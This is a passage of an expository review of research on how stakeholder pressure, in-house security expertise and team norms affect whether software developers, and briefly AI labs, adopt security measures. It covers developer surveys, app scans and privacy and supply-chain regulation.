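# How organisational pressure and in-house expertise shape whether AI developers implement safety measures

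## What drives a team to adopt protective measures, and how that is studied

In software development, a protective measure is any practice that aims to keep a product from doing harm. Examples include having a colleague review new code, testing before release, monitoring afterwards and, at a company that trains AI models, halting training. Guidance on such measures is plentiful and much of it is free, yet many teams leave out measures they know about. Researchers in software engineering and organisational psychology have looked for the reasons, and three recur: stakeholder pressure (who presses the team and for what), in-house expertise (whether the team can consult specialists inside its own organisation) and collaboration norms (what team members expect of one another).

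A case from an American software company shows all three at a small scale. Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) describe the company under the pseudonym XTech in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*. XTech has more than a thousand developers, and a tool scans their code whenever they send it to a shared repository. If the tool finds something that looks like a password or an access key, it blocks the submission, since anyone with access to the repository could otherwise read the secret. A developer with a feature due can then remove the secret, which took developers 6.6 attempts on average, abandon the submission, or bypass the check by typing a special string into the message that accompanies the code.

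In the year from June 2019, XTech's developers overrode 51.4% of the warnings, though not every override exposed a real password. Of 113 developers who answered a survey about a recent override, half said the tool had flagged something harmless or something that was in the code before they touched it. But 16 said that the credential was real and that they would leave it in place, usually because it belonged to a prototype or protected nothing they thought valuable. Others meant to remove it later. When asked why they had not done so immediately, they gave 15 responses, three of which were that removing it would have put a deadline at risk.

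### Pressure, expertise and norms

The deadline is one form of stakeholder pressure, which covers the demands that managers, customers, investors, rivals, regulators, staff or the public make on a team. These demands can favour or discourage protective measures, but talk of "pressure on developers" often doesn't specify which. A launch date pushes the developer towards the override, while a regulator who can fine the company pushes her towards taking the secret out. One customer may do both by wanting the feature on Friday and a clean security audit in the spring. So a finding that pressure raises or lowers adoption means little unless we know who applied the pressure and what they wanted.

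Rules don't always take priority over launch dates, either. For *DASP*, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists about what leads developers to adopt security practices. One specialist said that some organisations would give up security and pay the contract penalties if that left them better off financially.

In-house expertise also needs to be divided into whether a company employs specialists, whether its developers have access to them, and how quickly they answer. A company may employ security specialists whom its developers never meet. In *From Needs to Actions to Secure Apps?*, a 2020 survey of app developers by Weir, Hermann and Fahl, fewer than a quarter had access to security experts. Developers may also know whom to ask but wait weeks for an answer, which can give them another reason to bypass the check. An engineer in the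 interviews complained that a legal department and a privacy department both had to evaluate his team's system and were "just really slow" about it.

The specialists a team can consult differ in how much authority they have. Some can stop the work, while others can only advise, and a product manager may ship despite their advice. XTech's arrangement falls between the two. Each project's security experts set the deadline for invalidating and replacing an exposed secret, and later scans can block a build, but a developer can enter the override without first getting approval. One developer in the survey suggested requiring a manager to approve each override.

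In-house expertise can also lower adoption of protective measures. Larios-Vargas and colleagues found that when a team has someone in a security role, developers usually ignore security work or hand it over, because they do not consider it part of their job. The researchers cite an earlier study by Xie, Lipford and Chu, which also found that developers were more relaxed about security when experts were there to back them up. Whether the product ends up worse depends on whether the specialist can do the work that the rest of the team leaves. Some companies try to avoid the problem with security champions, team members who are not specialists but take a particular interest in security.

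Collaboration norms are a team's shared expectations about reviewing work, asking for help, raising concerns and settling disagreements. On one team, a reviewer who sees the override string will ask about it, while on another, everyone uses the string and new recruits learn it in their first week. In the XTech logs, 20% of the developers who received a warning accounted for 85% of the potential exposures. Differences in team norms could explain this pattern, but other explanations fit equally well. Those developers may work with the files that trigger most false alarms, or under tighter deadlines. Rahman and colleagues list such explanations but did not test any of them.

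A team's norms exist within a wider organisational climate, meaning what employees believe their organisation expects and rewards. Official messages are a poor guide to that climate. A senior engineer at a video game company told Larios-Vargas and colleagues that his employer was pushing for security and announced new rules in a monthly newsletter. But he also said that "making it work is more important in my organization than doing it securely" and that he would never take security seriously if nobody else did.

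Little research has been done at the group level. In *The Social Psychology of Software Security (Psycurity)*, Gren and Feldt (2024) argue that work on software security has concentrated on technical methods, and that the few psychological studies mostly concern individuals. They propose borrowing principles from organisations where accidents would have severe consequences, such as "expertise over authority", meaning that the person who knows most about a problem should have more say than the person with the highest rank. Their position paper presents no new data, and they list how deadline pressure affects a developer's intention to put security first as a question for future research.

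### Sorting the reasons: the DASP framework

Larios-Vargas and colleagues offer a way to sort these factors, based on COM-B, a general model from behavioural science in which people do something only if they have the capability, opportunity and motivation to do it. For software security, capability covers technical skill, the ability to talk to others about a problem, and knowledge of the risks. Opportunity covers time, money, tools and the example that colleagues set. Motivation includes considered beliefs and emotional reactions, such as frustration with management.

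The XTech developers fit this scheme quite neatly. Four survey responses came from people who lacked capability because they did not know what to use instead of a stored password. A deadline takes away opportunity, and a belief that the password protects nothing important weakens motivation. A training course would help the first group but do almost nothing for a developer who knows how to fix the problem and doesn't have enough time.

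The researchers identified 33 drivers in seven groups from the 28 interviews. All but one of the interviewees mentioned the organisation's promotion of security, 18 mentioned the presence of a security role, and nine mentioned outside incentives and compliance with regulations. Five of the nine security specialists mentioned these outside pressures, compared with only four of the 19 engineers, so outside rules may reach developers mostly second-hand.

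These counts show how many engineers raised a subject, not how strongly it affects behaviour. The researchers recruited the engineers from their own industry contacts. They also based the interview questions on the COM-B model, so the answers' fit with the model is weak evidence for it. The researchers say they did not consider group dynamics such as organisational climate, so the framework is weakest on norms. It is more useful as a diagnostic checklist than as a theory of which driver matters most.

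### Where an AI lab can skip a measure

A team at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, faces the same choice as the XTech developer at several stages. The lab trains a model, lets its own staff use it, tests it for dangerous abilities and safeguard failures, then releases it to the public and monitors its use. The order varies, and testing often overlaps with training and internal use. Many labs publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards. A team can skip a measure at any stage. It can keep training before anyone has explained a worrying result, or give staff access before the tests are complete. It can cut a month of testing to a week to meet a fixed launch date, and OpenAI staff have warned about this kind of haste. It can also test an early version and ship a later one, or release the model with monitoring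 that covers only part of its use. XTech logs each override, but a lab may decide to skip a measure in a meeting, and outsiders may never hear of it.

### Adoption and outcome

Adoption means that a team uses a measure, and outcome means that the product has fewer faults or does less harm. Either can easily happen without the other, but most research measures only adoption because it is much easier to observe.

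Adoption is usually a matter of degree. The Building Security In Maturity Model, a long-running scheme for assessing companies, records whether an organisation has adopted each of 128 security activities. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) follows its method but replaces the yes or no with five values, to show how far along an organisation is. The five values could show that a lab running a safety test on one model in three has partly adopted the test, which a yes or no would hide.

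The XTech study provides little evidence about outcomes. Rahman and colleagues counted blocked submissions as successes for the tool without checking whether each blocked string was really a secret.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied 146,951 packages in npm, a public collection of reusable JavaScript code. An automatic tool called Scorecard scored each project on practices such as code review. The researchers compared these scores with the number of known, unfixed vulnerabilities in the project and in the outside code it relied on, and with how long the project took to adopt updates and security fixes. Projects with higher overall scores had fewer known vulnerabilities. An earlier study of 2,422 packages from the same research group, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), had found that projects with higher scores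 had more vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams thought this was partly because the earlier study didn't control for project characteristics, and partly because it compared current scores with every vulnerability ever reported.

Code review was still the exception, as projects that practised it had more reported vulnerabilities than similar projects that did not. The researchers suggest that reviewers find faults that would otherwise stay hidden. This is plausible, and it means that the number of known faults can rise as a product gets safer. But code review was also associated with slower updates and repairs, which better detection does not obviously explain.

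### What each kind of evidence can establish

Surveys can reach many people at once and collect their reasons, but the answers are self-reported, and people forget, guess and protect themselves. In pilot surveys at XTech, developers worried that they might be blamed for introducing vulnerabilities, so Rahman and colleagues made the final survey anonymous. They also invited only developers who had overridden a warning in the past seven days, because answers about older cases had seemed unreliable. Three quarters of those invited did not reply. The company's logs avoid these problems, but they record only what developers did, not why. The study has a major advantage over most others because it has both kinds of data on the same behaviour.

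Field studies follow a team at work, sometimes for months, and can show how one event led to another. Poller and colleagues studied an agile development group and found, as Larios-Vargas and colleagues summarise it, that when managers saw security as competing with features for resources, developers also came to think it wasn't worth the effort. A survey would probably have missed this order of events. The weakness of field studies is their small samples, since a single team may not be typical.

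In an experiment, the researcher can choose at random which developers receive help, so a later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the help. Experiments can also show that a sensible idea helps less than expected. Braz and colleagues gave code reviewers a security checklist, and these reviewers found no more vulnerabilities than others who had only been told to look for security problems. The drawback is that participants in an hour-long task don't face a launch date or a manager whose opinion will matter to them next year.

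For frontier labs, the evidence is largely press reports and the companies' own statements. A good press report can establish that an event took place, when it happened and who objected, but not how common such events are, because reporters hear about the tests that people fought over and not the ones that ran without trouble. The evidence also depends on which sources, often anonymous, choose to talk and what companies choose to publish.

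Many of the numbers in this field are correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities move together. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is no such pattern. Zahan and Williams used a version based on rank order, comparing projects' ranking by number of contributors with their ranking by code review score. They got 0.61, a fairly strong agreement. This does not mean that 61% of large projects review their code, or that adding contributors would cause a project to do so.

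The usual problem is confounding, where a third factor affects both the number of security experts and the number of checks. A large firm may have more of both because it has more money, so the two would correlate across firms even if the experts never spoke to developers. Self-reporting can also produce a correlation, because a developer who cares about security may be more likely to notice the experts at her firm and remember the checks she ran than a colleague who cares less.

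Statistical adjustment helps, but the result can depend on the method. Zahan and Williams analysed repair times in two ways for the roughly 22,000 packages that had the data. A regression that adjusted for each project's age, size, contributors, downloads and direct dependencies linked higher security scores to faster repair. But when they matched high-scoring projects with low-scoring ones that were similar on the same five characteristics, the high scorers took about 75 days longer. When they split the data, high scores tended to go with faster repair in larger, newer projects with more contributors, and with slower repair in smaller, older ones.

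Two credible methods with the same controls gave opposite answers, so the effect on repair time is best treated as unknown. Zahan and Williams's data also came from a single point in time, so it is unclear whether the practices preceded the results. Matching can only balance measured factors. Zahan and Williams list organisational resources, developer expertise and security culture among the factors that might still distort their results, and these cover much of what the three drivers are supposed to be.

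## A survey of Android developers and a scan of their apps

Weir and colleagues asked Android developers which security checks they used, then downloaded apps those developers had published and scanned them for faults. Developers who had help from security experts reported using far more checks than those without it, but neither the help nor the checks were associated with fewer faults in the apps.

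### The respondents and the scores

In early 2019 the researchers collected the public details of about 3.6 million apps in Google Play, the main Android app store. They kept the 312,369 developer accounts that had an app with more than 100 downloads and at least one update, because early trials had shown that people who made only simple apps had little of interest to say about security. In May they emailed a random 55,000 of these accounts, and 605 people started the questionnaire, of whom 345 finished it. After the researchers removed implausibly fast replies, about 330 remained (the paper gives both 330 and 335).

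The results therefore cover only about 0.6% of the people invited. The invitation did not mention security, which should have reduced any bias towards security enthusiasts, and the respondents' apps had ratings and download counts similar to those of all the invited developers' apps. But the respondents had a median of 12 years' experience in software development, compared with eight for Android developers in a large survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Two people wrote that they had not completed the survey because their apps had no security aspects. Others may have dropped out for the same reason, in which case the results overstate how much attention developers give to security.

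The main survey questions were about five assurance techniques, which are routine checks for security faults. In a threat assessment, the team works out who might attack the app and how. Configuration review uses a tool to look for outside libraries with known vulnerabilities, and static analysis uses one to examine the code without running it. In a code review, someone other than the developer reads the code for security problems. Penetration testing usually brings in specialists who try to break into the app.

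For each technique, a developer got 0 points if she had never considered it, 1 if she had decided against it, 2 for occasional use, 3 for use at every release and 4 for use at every build, meaning each time she assembled a new version of the app. The total across the five techniques runs from 0 to 20. A developer who has considered and rejected all five gets 5 points, while one who runs static analysis at every build and has never thought about the other four gets only 4. The score therefore mixes awareness with adoption, and an expert could raise it just by mentioning the techniques, even if the developer adopted none of them. Weir and colleagues acknowledged that their scoring rested on assumptions, but expected any inconsistencies to add noise without hiding the overall trends. That seems too generous if experts make developers more aware of the techniques, because the error would then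 make experts look more effective than they are.

The expertise support score was 0 for no help, 1 for a security champion, 2 for a professional expert and 3 for both. Perceived need for security was the sum of three ratings, each from 0 to 4, of how important it was to resist attackers, protect users' privacy and have security for the sake of sales. Developers also rated their own security knowledge from 0 to 4. The researchers estimated security updates by multiplying the number of releases a year by the share of their content devoted to security fixes. For example, a developer who released monthly and devoted a quarter of that content to security fixes would have three security updates a year. The researchers then took a logarithm so that a few very frequent updaters would not dominate the results.

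Perceived need is the closest of these scores to stakeholder pressure, but it is only a rough measure of it. It measures what a developer believes matters for her app and its sales, but not whether a manager asked for a check or whether a release date left no time for one.

### Expert help and the use of checks

Professional security experts supported 17% of the developers, 18% had a security champion and 7% had both. If those percentages share the same base, about 72% had neither. Only a third of the experts belonged to the development team. The experts' most common task was penetration testing (44%), followed by design reviews (39%), audits (33%) and training (27%).

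More than 60% of respondents considered security very or extremely important to their users. But fewer than half had ever used any of the five techniques, and about a quarter used one or more regularly.

The table below shows the correlations between the scores. The figure in brackets is the correlation squared, which is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for.

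| | Use of assurance techniques | Security updates |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise support | 0.56 (31%) | 0.16 (3%) |
| Perceived need for security | 0.37 (14%) | 0.25 (6%) |
| Developer knowledge | 0.27 (7%) | 0.03 (under 1%) |
| Use of assurance techniques | – | 0.41 (17%) |

Adding 31%, 14% and 7% would suggest that the three factors together account for about half of the differences in the use of checks, but this total is probably too high because the factors are almost certainly related. A bank that considers security vital, for example, is more likely to hire an expert, so some of the variation that goes with expertise also goes with need, and adding the shares counts it twice.

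Two factors together account for a share of the variation in the use of checks equal to (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²), where a and b are their correlations with that use and c is their correlation with each other. Weir and colleagues did not publish c for expertise and need. If c were 0.4, the two factors together would account for about 34% of the variation, compared with 45% from simple addition. Need would then add only three percentage points to the share that expertise accounts for alone. A regression with all the factors would have given the combined share, but the researchers only analysed the scores in pairs.

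The figures for security updates are much lower, with expertise support accounting for about 3% of the variation and developers' own knowledge for practically none. The correlation for knowledge is 0.03, which does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that developers' security expertise goes with more frequent updates. The use of assurance techniques is more strongly linked to updates, perhaps because checks find faults that then need fixing, or because conscientious teams do both. Expert help is much more clearly associated with more checking than with more security updates. The researchers estimate that between 59% and 70% of Android developers issue less than one security update a year.

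The survey also suggests that experts were not the main drivers of adoption. Weir and colleagues looked at developers who regularly used only two or three techniques, to see which ones teams take up first. They expected expert-led teams to combine threat assessment with penetration testing, since experts can do both themselves. But only 18% of this group used that pair, while 37% combined static analysis with configuration review, both of which rely on tools. Asked what had led to recent security changes, respondents most often named developers' own initiative. People tend to credit themselves for improvements, so this answer is weaker evidence than the pattern of techniques.

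The next most prominent reason was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which affects any app sold in Europe. Of the respondents, 133 said they had made changes because of it. Most had only added a pop-up or changed their privacy policy, which Weir and colleagues called cosmetic, and 33 had made substantive changes to improve users' security or privacy. The questionnaire may have missed some substantive changes, because its only ready-made answers were adding pop-ups, changing the privacy policy, and removing analytics or the advertising based on it. Respondents had to type in anything else. The researchers also accept that many apps may have needed only cosmetic changes.

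### What the scanners found

The researchers managed to download 454 apps and got full results for 358 of them. They used three main tools. CogniCrypt checks for mistakes in the way an app calls cryptographic functions, such as choosing a weak form of encryption. The researchers looked for insecure connections with MalloDroid and some checks on the servers that the apps contact. FlowDroid traces private data, such as the phone's location, to points where it could leave the phone, such as the sending of a text message.

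Only 20% of the apps had no reported faults. By category, 70% had none involving connections, but only about a third had none involving cryptography, and a similar share had none involving private data.

Weir and colleagues then correlated each of the three scan scores with each of the four survey scores, giving 12 correlations. A higher scan score meant fewer reported faults, so a positive correlation would mean that developers with higher survey scores tended to have apps with fewer reported faults. The largest positive correlation was 0.02. The use of assurance techniques had correlations of 0.02 with the score for privacy leaks, −0.08 with the score for connections and −0.13 with the score for cryptography. The correlations for perceived need for security were all within 0.06 of zero.

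These results cannot rule out a small benefit. The published figures suggest that each correlation is based on a little over 200 apps, so a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected. But the study would very likely have detected a link between checks and cleaner apps if it were as strong as the link between experts and checks.

Apps whose developers had experts or champions tended to have more reported cryptographic faults, the opposite of what might be expected. This result attracted the most attention in the paper. The correlation between expertise support and the cryptography score was −0.17, with a p-value of 0.016. If there were no real link, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about 1.6% of the time.

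The paper is inconsistent about whether that is rare enough. In their methods section, Weir and colleagues lowered the usual 5% threshold to 1%, because running several tests makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. They also used 1% to mark which results were significant, and this one misses that threshold. But when discussing it, they divided 5% by three instead of five, which gives a threshold of 1.7%, and called the result "only just significant". Dividing by all 12 correlations would give 0.4%. Elsewhere, they compared apps with few downloads to the rest, got two p-values of about 0.016, and dismissed both as suggestive but not significant given the number of tests. The finding about experts should be treated the same way. The abstract reports it without this caveat, and even says that having experts or champions involved "led to" more cryptographic issues. If the link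 is real, it accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

The researchers think experts probably get teams to use cryptography where an app needs it, rather than creating these faults themselves. More cryptographic code leaves more room for mistakes that CogniCrypt can find. An app that stores passwords as plain text contains no such mistakes, so the scan can find fewer faults in it than in one that encrypts passwords imperfectly. The paper does not report the number of faults per cryptographic call, which would have been a simple way to test this explanation.

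The checks themselves showed no benefit, and this needs a different explanation. Most of the code in an app comes from outside libraries, and the tools could not reliably separate it from the developer's own code. A careful developer who uses a faulty library therefore gets the same bad result as a careless one. The tools also count possible faults, which nobody confirmed. FlowDroid, for example, cannot distinguish a privacy leak from an app that sends the user's location because that is its purpose. Developers with several apps answered the survey about the one they updated most often, but the researchers could scan only free apps and may have scanned a different one.

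Weak links between security practices and faults also appear outside Android. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, statistical models based on projects' security practices accounted for only 9% to 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities across packages from npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). Either common practices do less than their advocates hope, or researchers measure faults too crudely to detect the benefit. The Android scans cannot show which is true, so they are a poor reason to tell a team to drop its checks.

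### Do experts cause the extra checks?

The correlation of 0.56 is the study's strongest evidence for in-house expertise, but Weir and colleagues doubt that it shows simple cause and effect. They point out that security professionals tend to work on products that need security, so a product's need for security could explain both the expert's presence and the checks.

Another problem is that only 42% of respondents worked in a team. Developers who work alone have no teammate to act as a champion or review their code. Since the expertise score counts champions and the technique score counts reviews by someone else, people in teams would tend to score higher on both even if champions and experts had no influence. Repeating the analysis with only developers in teams would remove much of this problem, but the published results don't include that.

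The two scores also overlap in what they measure. A developer whose outside expert runs a penetration test at every release gets 2 points for having an expert and another 3 for penetration testing, although both scores count the same work. Penetration testing was the experts' most common task, so this overlap could explain a fair part of the correlation. Having an expert would still mean more testing, but the correlation wouldn't show that the expert had changed how the developers themselves work.

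Finally, both scores come from the same person's answers. The researchers checked how often developers said they released updates against the date of the last update in the store. The correlation was 0.38, which is reassuring but moderate, partly because the store date could belong to a different app. They had no similar check on answers about assurance techniques.

Having someone to ask is still strongly associated with reporting more checks, more so than the developer's own knowledge is. This suggests that training developers may not fully substitute for giving them access to specialists.

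### Motivated developers, unhelpful organisations

Research on developers in larger firms helps to explain why knowledge alone might have little effect. In *Think secure from the beginning*, Assal and Chiasson (2019) surveyed 123 developers employed in Canada and the United States. The median team had eight members, and 60% of the developers worked for companies with at least 500 employees, so they worked within far more organisational structure than the typical Android respondent. On average, they estimated that 19% of their team's effort went into security, but the median estimate was only 10%.

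These developers mostly rejected excuses for neglecting security. Assal and Chiasson gave them 29 possible reasons for putting it off, and the one they endorsed most was that their company had no formal plan or process for it. The second was not knowing about tools that could analyse their code. Developers in companies with fewer than 500 employees were more likely to cite competing priorities, missing plans, or a lack of knowledge and tools, but the differences were small. Company size made no detectable difference to the share of effort that went into security. Teams that practised test-driven development, writing tests before code, reported more effort than other teams.

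Most participants with a security problem to fix turned to colleagues who had faced a similar one and asked more experienced people for advice. They relied on this company-wide support more than on their own mental checklists. This fits the Android survey, where checking was linked much more strongly to access to help than to personal knowledge.

Assal and Chiasson concluded that developers are motivated and that the main obstacles are organisational. Their evidence for the obstacles is better than their evidence for the motivation. They asked participants to rate possible endings to the sentence "I care about security because...", which makes it awkward to say they don't care. Financial reward came last among 21 motives, and the researchers suggest that companies should concentrate on internal motivation rather than rely mainly on rewards. But participants were rating whether their security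 work was financially rewarding. A developer whose employer pays nothing extra for it would disagree, even if a bonus would change her behaviour. Developers also have an obvious reason to blame the lack of a plan before blaming themselves.

Other answers are less easily explained by participants wanting to look good. Seven participants who had shipped vulnerable code said that if they ran out of time, they would release the product anyway, with a way to disable the risky feature remotely. Another 33 said that security mattered to their team and that they were satisfied with how the team handled it, but that their software probably had vulnerabilities. Of these, 15 said they lacked at least one thing they needed, such as time, budget or knowledge. Experiencing a real problem seemed to change attitudes. Among the 43 participants whose software had had a security issue, 79% said it had raised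 their own concern in the long term, and 74% said the same of upper management.

An earlier interview study, *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018), shows in more detail what lack of support means. It covered 15 teams, described by 13 developers. Six teams considered security at most stages of their work, and the other nine barely or not at all. In those nine, a developer could expect blame for a feature that didn't work but not for a security fault. One of these developers had recently taken an online course in web security and tried several testing tools, but he never used them on his own code at work because it was "not that much of a priority". In the Android survey, he would probably have scored well for knowledge and poorly for assurance techniques.

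Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025), in *Software security in practice*, reanalysed the same 13 interviews to study motivation, so their data predate the 2019 survey despite the later publication date. Some developers felt unable to deal with security because they lacked time, money or tools. Others saw no point in it because nobody would hold them responsible, and a few resisted practices that clashed with their own way of coding. The researchers placed motives on a scale from external, such as fear of an audit, to internal, such as concern for users, and argued that security improves when developers come to value it themselves. That conclusion relies heavily on self-determination theory, which holds that people perform better when they act from their own interest or values. Nobody inspected the participants' code to check whether this is true of software security.

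External pressure mattered at one large company, where an engineer said auditors examined every code submission and review. He said the company would have no customers if it lost its certification. He appears to be the same engineer who said in the 2018 paper that he did no security testing because that was someone else's job. The audit was a safety audit, so it may have enforced the checks it covered without making him look for anything else.

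Another interviewee had worked at two of the companies, and his account is the closest these studies come to comparing the same developer with and without support. At his previous employer, a "security council" of in-house experts advised developers on their designs. Assal and Chiasson counted his team there among the six that took security seriously, and his current team among the nine that did not. In his current job, he knew that tools existed to scan code for vulnerabilities, but nobody required them and he did not trust his colleagues to run them. "I know I'm certainly not going to," he said. This is one man's account, and the companies no doubt differed in more than the council, but he is unlikely to have lost his knowledge of security when he changed jobs.

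## Privacy law and supply-chain rules as pressure on developers

Regulators seldom deal with developers directly. Someone in the company has to learn what a law requires, decide how seriously to take it and turn it into work for a team. This process can greatly weaken the law's effect, as it did with the Android developers who responded to the GDPR mostly with cosmetic changes. Research on privacy law and on security rules for software suppliers suggests that outside rules lead companies to adopt measures, but often only the minimum that will satisfy whoever requires them.

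### American developers and a European law

*From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) studied how the GDPR influences developers in the United States. The researchers surveyed 156 developers between March and June 2020, about two years after the law took effect, and did not mention privacy when recruiting them. Ninety-four worked for organisations that operated only in North America, and 45 for organisations that operated in Europe. A company with no European office can still fall under the law if it has European customers, but many of these developers probably worked for firms that had no legal duty to comply. The researchers saw this as an advantage, since any influence on such firms has to come through the market or the organisation itself.

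The study used four scores built from developers' ratings on five-point scales. The first measured the perceived importance of the GDPR, with statements such as "Since the GDPR, privacy issues are more frequently discussed at my work." The second, organisational privacy climate, covered whether management was sincere about protecting users and whether the developer knew whom to ask about a privacy problem. The third, attitudes, covered developers' views on what software should do, such as letting users control what it collects about them. The fourth, practices, measured how often developers took steps such as restricting access to personal data, anonymising it or encrypting it in transit.

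The researchers wanted to know whether climate and attitudes mediate the law's influence, meaning that the law changes practice by way of them. For example, a privacy law might lead managers to praise careful handling of data (climate), so that their developers come to value privacy (attitudes) and then anonymise more records. If the developers also anonymise records because a company lawyer gave them a list of duties, that influence appears in the model as a direct effect, which means only that it did not pass through anything the researchers measured.

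Ayalon and colleagues used structural equation modelling, which estimates several such links at once. Each link, or path, has a coefficient in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread around the average. A path of 0.5 means that developers who score one standard deviation higher on the first measure tend to score half a standard deviation higher on the second, if they are equal on the other factors that the model connects to the second measure.

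| Path | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived importance of GDPR to climate | 0.456 | under 0.001 |
| Climate to attitudes | 0.414 | 0.002 |
| Attitudes to practices | 0.353 | 0.001 |
| Perceived importance of GDPR to practices | 0.695 | under 0.001 |
| Perceived importance of GDPR to attitudes | 0.135 | 0.225 |
| Climate to practices | 0.019 | 0.891 |

The first three rows form the chain. If a developer rates the GDPR's importance one standard deviation above average, the model predicts that her company's climate will be 0.456 standard deviations above average. Each standard deviation of climate goes with 0.414 standard deviations of attitudes, so this adds about 0.189 (0.456 × 0.414) to her attitudes. Multiplying that by 0.353, the link between attitudes and practices, gives an indirect effect of about 0.067 standard deviations more privacy practices, with a 95% confidence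 interval from 0.023 to 0.233. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size could be a third of the estimate or more than three times as large.

The direct path from the law to practice, at 0.695, is about ten times stronger than the chain through climate. By Ayalon and colleagues' own figures, climate accounts for only a small part of the association between the law and practice, although they name it in their paper's title and recommend it as a way to influence practice.

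They also found no direct path from climate to practices. The two had a simple correlation of 0.40, but climate explained almost nothing more once the model accounted for attitudes and the perceived importance of the GDPR. Two earlier studies, one of privacy and one of security, had found a direct link. The researchers suggest that the privacy study did so because it left out the law.

Another possible reason is that the GDPR score partly measures privacy climate. The score counts more frequent discussion of privacy at work towards the importance of the law, although such discussion is surely part of an organisation's privacy climate. The researchers removed a very similar statement, about discussions in staff meetings, from their climate questions because it did not fit well with the others.

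### Perceived importance and legal exposure

The overlap between perceived importance and practices is more serious. The researchers measured the perceived importance of the GDPR by asking about changes in practice: whether the developer's company had collected less personal information since the law, whether it told users more, and whether the developer had learned new privacy techniques. A developer who thought the law extremely important but whose employer had ignored it would get a fairly low score for importance. Part of the 0.695 therefore comes from this overlap, so it is not a reliable estimate of the effect of persuading developers to take the law seriously.

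The score also does not measure legal exposure. The survey's closest measure was where the organisation operated. The researchers first included this in the model, then dropped it, along with five other background factors, because it had no significant effect. Only 45 of the developers worked at organisations operating in Europe, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the survey does not support the idea that developers protect privacy more where the law clearly applies to their employer.

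The order of the chain is also an assumption. The survey measured everything at one time, and a company with a strong privacy climate may well teach its developers about the GDPR, which leads them to rate it as important. The climate would then come before the perceived importance, but the correlation would be the same. Ayalon and colleagues based their model on social cognitive theory, which holds that surroundings, beliefs and behaviour influence one another over time. They accept that a single survey cannot establish cause, but they still write of the law's "deep influence" on developers.

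Answers to one question raise doubts about the self-reported practices. When asked whether they collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later, 43% of developers said they did so occasionally or often. The researchers left this item out of the final practice score because it is the opposite of protecting privacy. They do not mention reversing its scoring in their earlier analysis. If they did not, developers who reported more protective practices also tended to report collecting data this way more often. The practice score may therefore partly reflect how much personal data developers handle, or how readily they agree with survey statements.

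There is better evidence that the GDPR affected American products, because it comes from the products themselves rather than from self-reports. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues examined tracking on websites and, according to Ayalon and colleagues, found that the law had affected American sites about as much as European ones.

### Company culture and regional law

Prybylo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries for *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams*. According to the summary by Ayalon and colleagues, privacy practices depended mainly on the organisation's culture and less on the regulations in its region. Respondents at companies with a chief privacy officer had more confidence in their employer's privacy measures, but having such an officer did not correlate with privacy outcomes.

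The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Ayalon and colleagues measured how much the law seemed to matter inside the company, while Prybylo and colleagues compared the regulations outside it. A company in Ohio may have reorganised itself around the GDPR while one in Berlin ignores it. In both surveys, where a company operates appears to reveal rather little about how its developers handle data.

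But comparing regions probably understates what law can do. If a contractor in India follows the GDPR because a German client demands it, practices in India and Germany will look alike even though the law changed both. Researchers would then attribute the remaining differences between companies to culture, even if some came from how seriously each company took the law. Comparing similar companies before and after a new law would separate the effects of law and culture better than either survey could. Ayalon and colleagues expect their chain to hold for the EU's AI Act, but that is untested.

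### Rules for software suppliers

An attacker who tampers with one software supplier's code can reach all of that supplier's customers. Governments have responded by asking suppliers for proof of security. In the United States, a 2021 executive order called on companies selling software to the federal government to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components. If a component turns out to have a flaw, buyers can use the list to find which of their products contain it.

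In July 2025, a research centre funded by the National Science Foundation brought together 12 people from six US government agencies to discuss such measures. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) report in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* that the participants credited compliance with much of the improvement in security, including most of the adoption of SBOMs. The participants did not know how they would get vendors to change without regulation, but they also said that compliance "is not motivating". At earlier meetings in the same series, industry participants had described SBOMs as a box to tick, with companies doing only the minimum.

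One participant was still meeting resistance from vendors who supplied partial lists of the software in their products, or who said the products contained open-source software but not which. A large agency could use its buying power to insist on a full list, but smaller agencies could not, and sometimes no other vendor sold what they needed. Another participant said that some companies had made their projects open source to avoid having to attest that they had built them securely.

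The vendors argued that the government did not directly require them to hand over a full SBOM. Hamer and colleagues describe the 2021 order as requiring one, but participants agreed that its wording was voluntary. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on whether a rule exists, its weak results are little evidence of how companies would respond to a rule with clear penalties.

The participants also doubted that the paperwork showed much about the product. On a form introduced in 2023, a supplier's chief executive attests that the company follows secure development practices. They pointed out that a company can follow such practices and still produce insecure software. An executive order in 2025 would have required technical proof that a computer could check, but a later order withdrew that requirement.

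Two months after the government meeting, the same centre held one for ten practitioners from eight companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practitioners thought leaders could set expectations, but developers would keep up a practice only if they believed it was worthwhile and had support for it. The practitioners favoured measures that fit into developers' existing work. They also recommended staging attacks on a company's own systems, because these demonstrations often persuaded executives to invest.

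These reports summarise private conversations among small, invited groups, and the researchers did not count how many people agreed with each point. The government participants spoke largely as customers, who could see that a vendor had sent an incomplete list but knew less about what motivated its developers. Their remark about motivation is only an impression, though a plausible one, especially alongside the practitioners' comments.

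### Signatures that nobody checks

Software signing protects only people who verify the signatures, so a company can adopt it with little effect. The company uses a secret key to attach a signature to its software, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the software and whether it has changed since.

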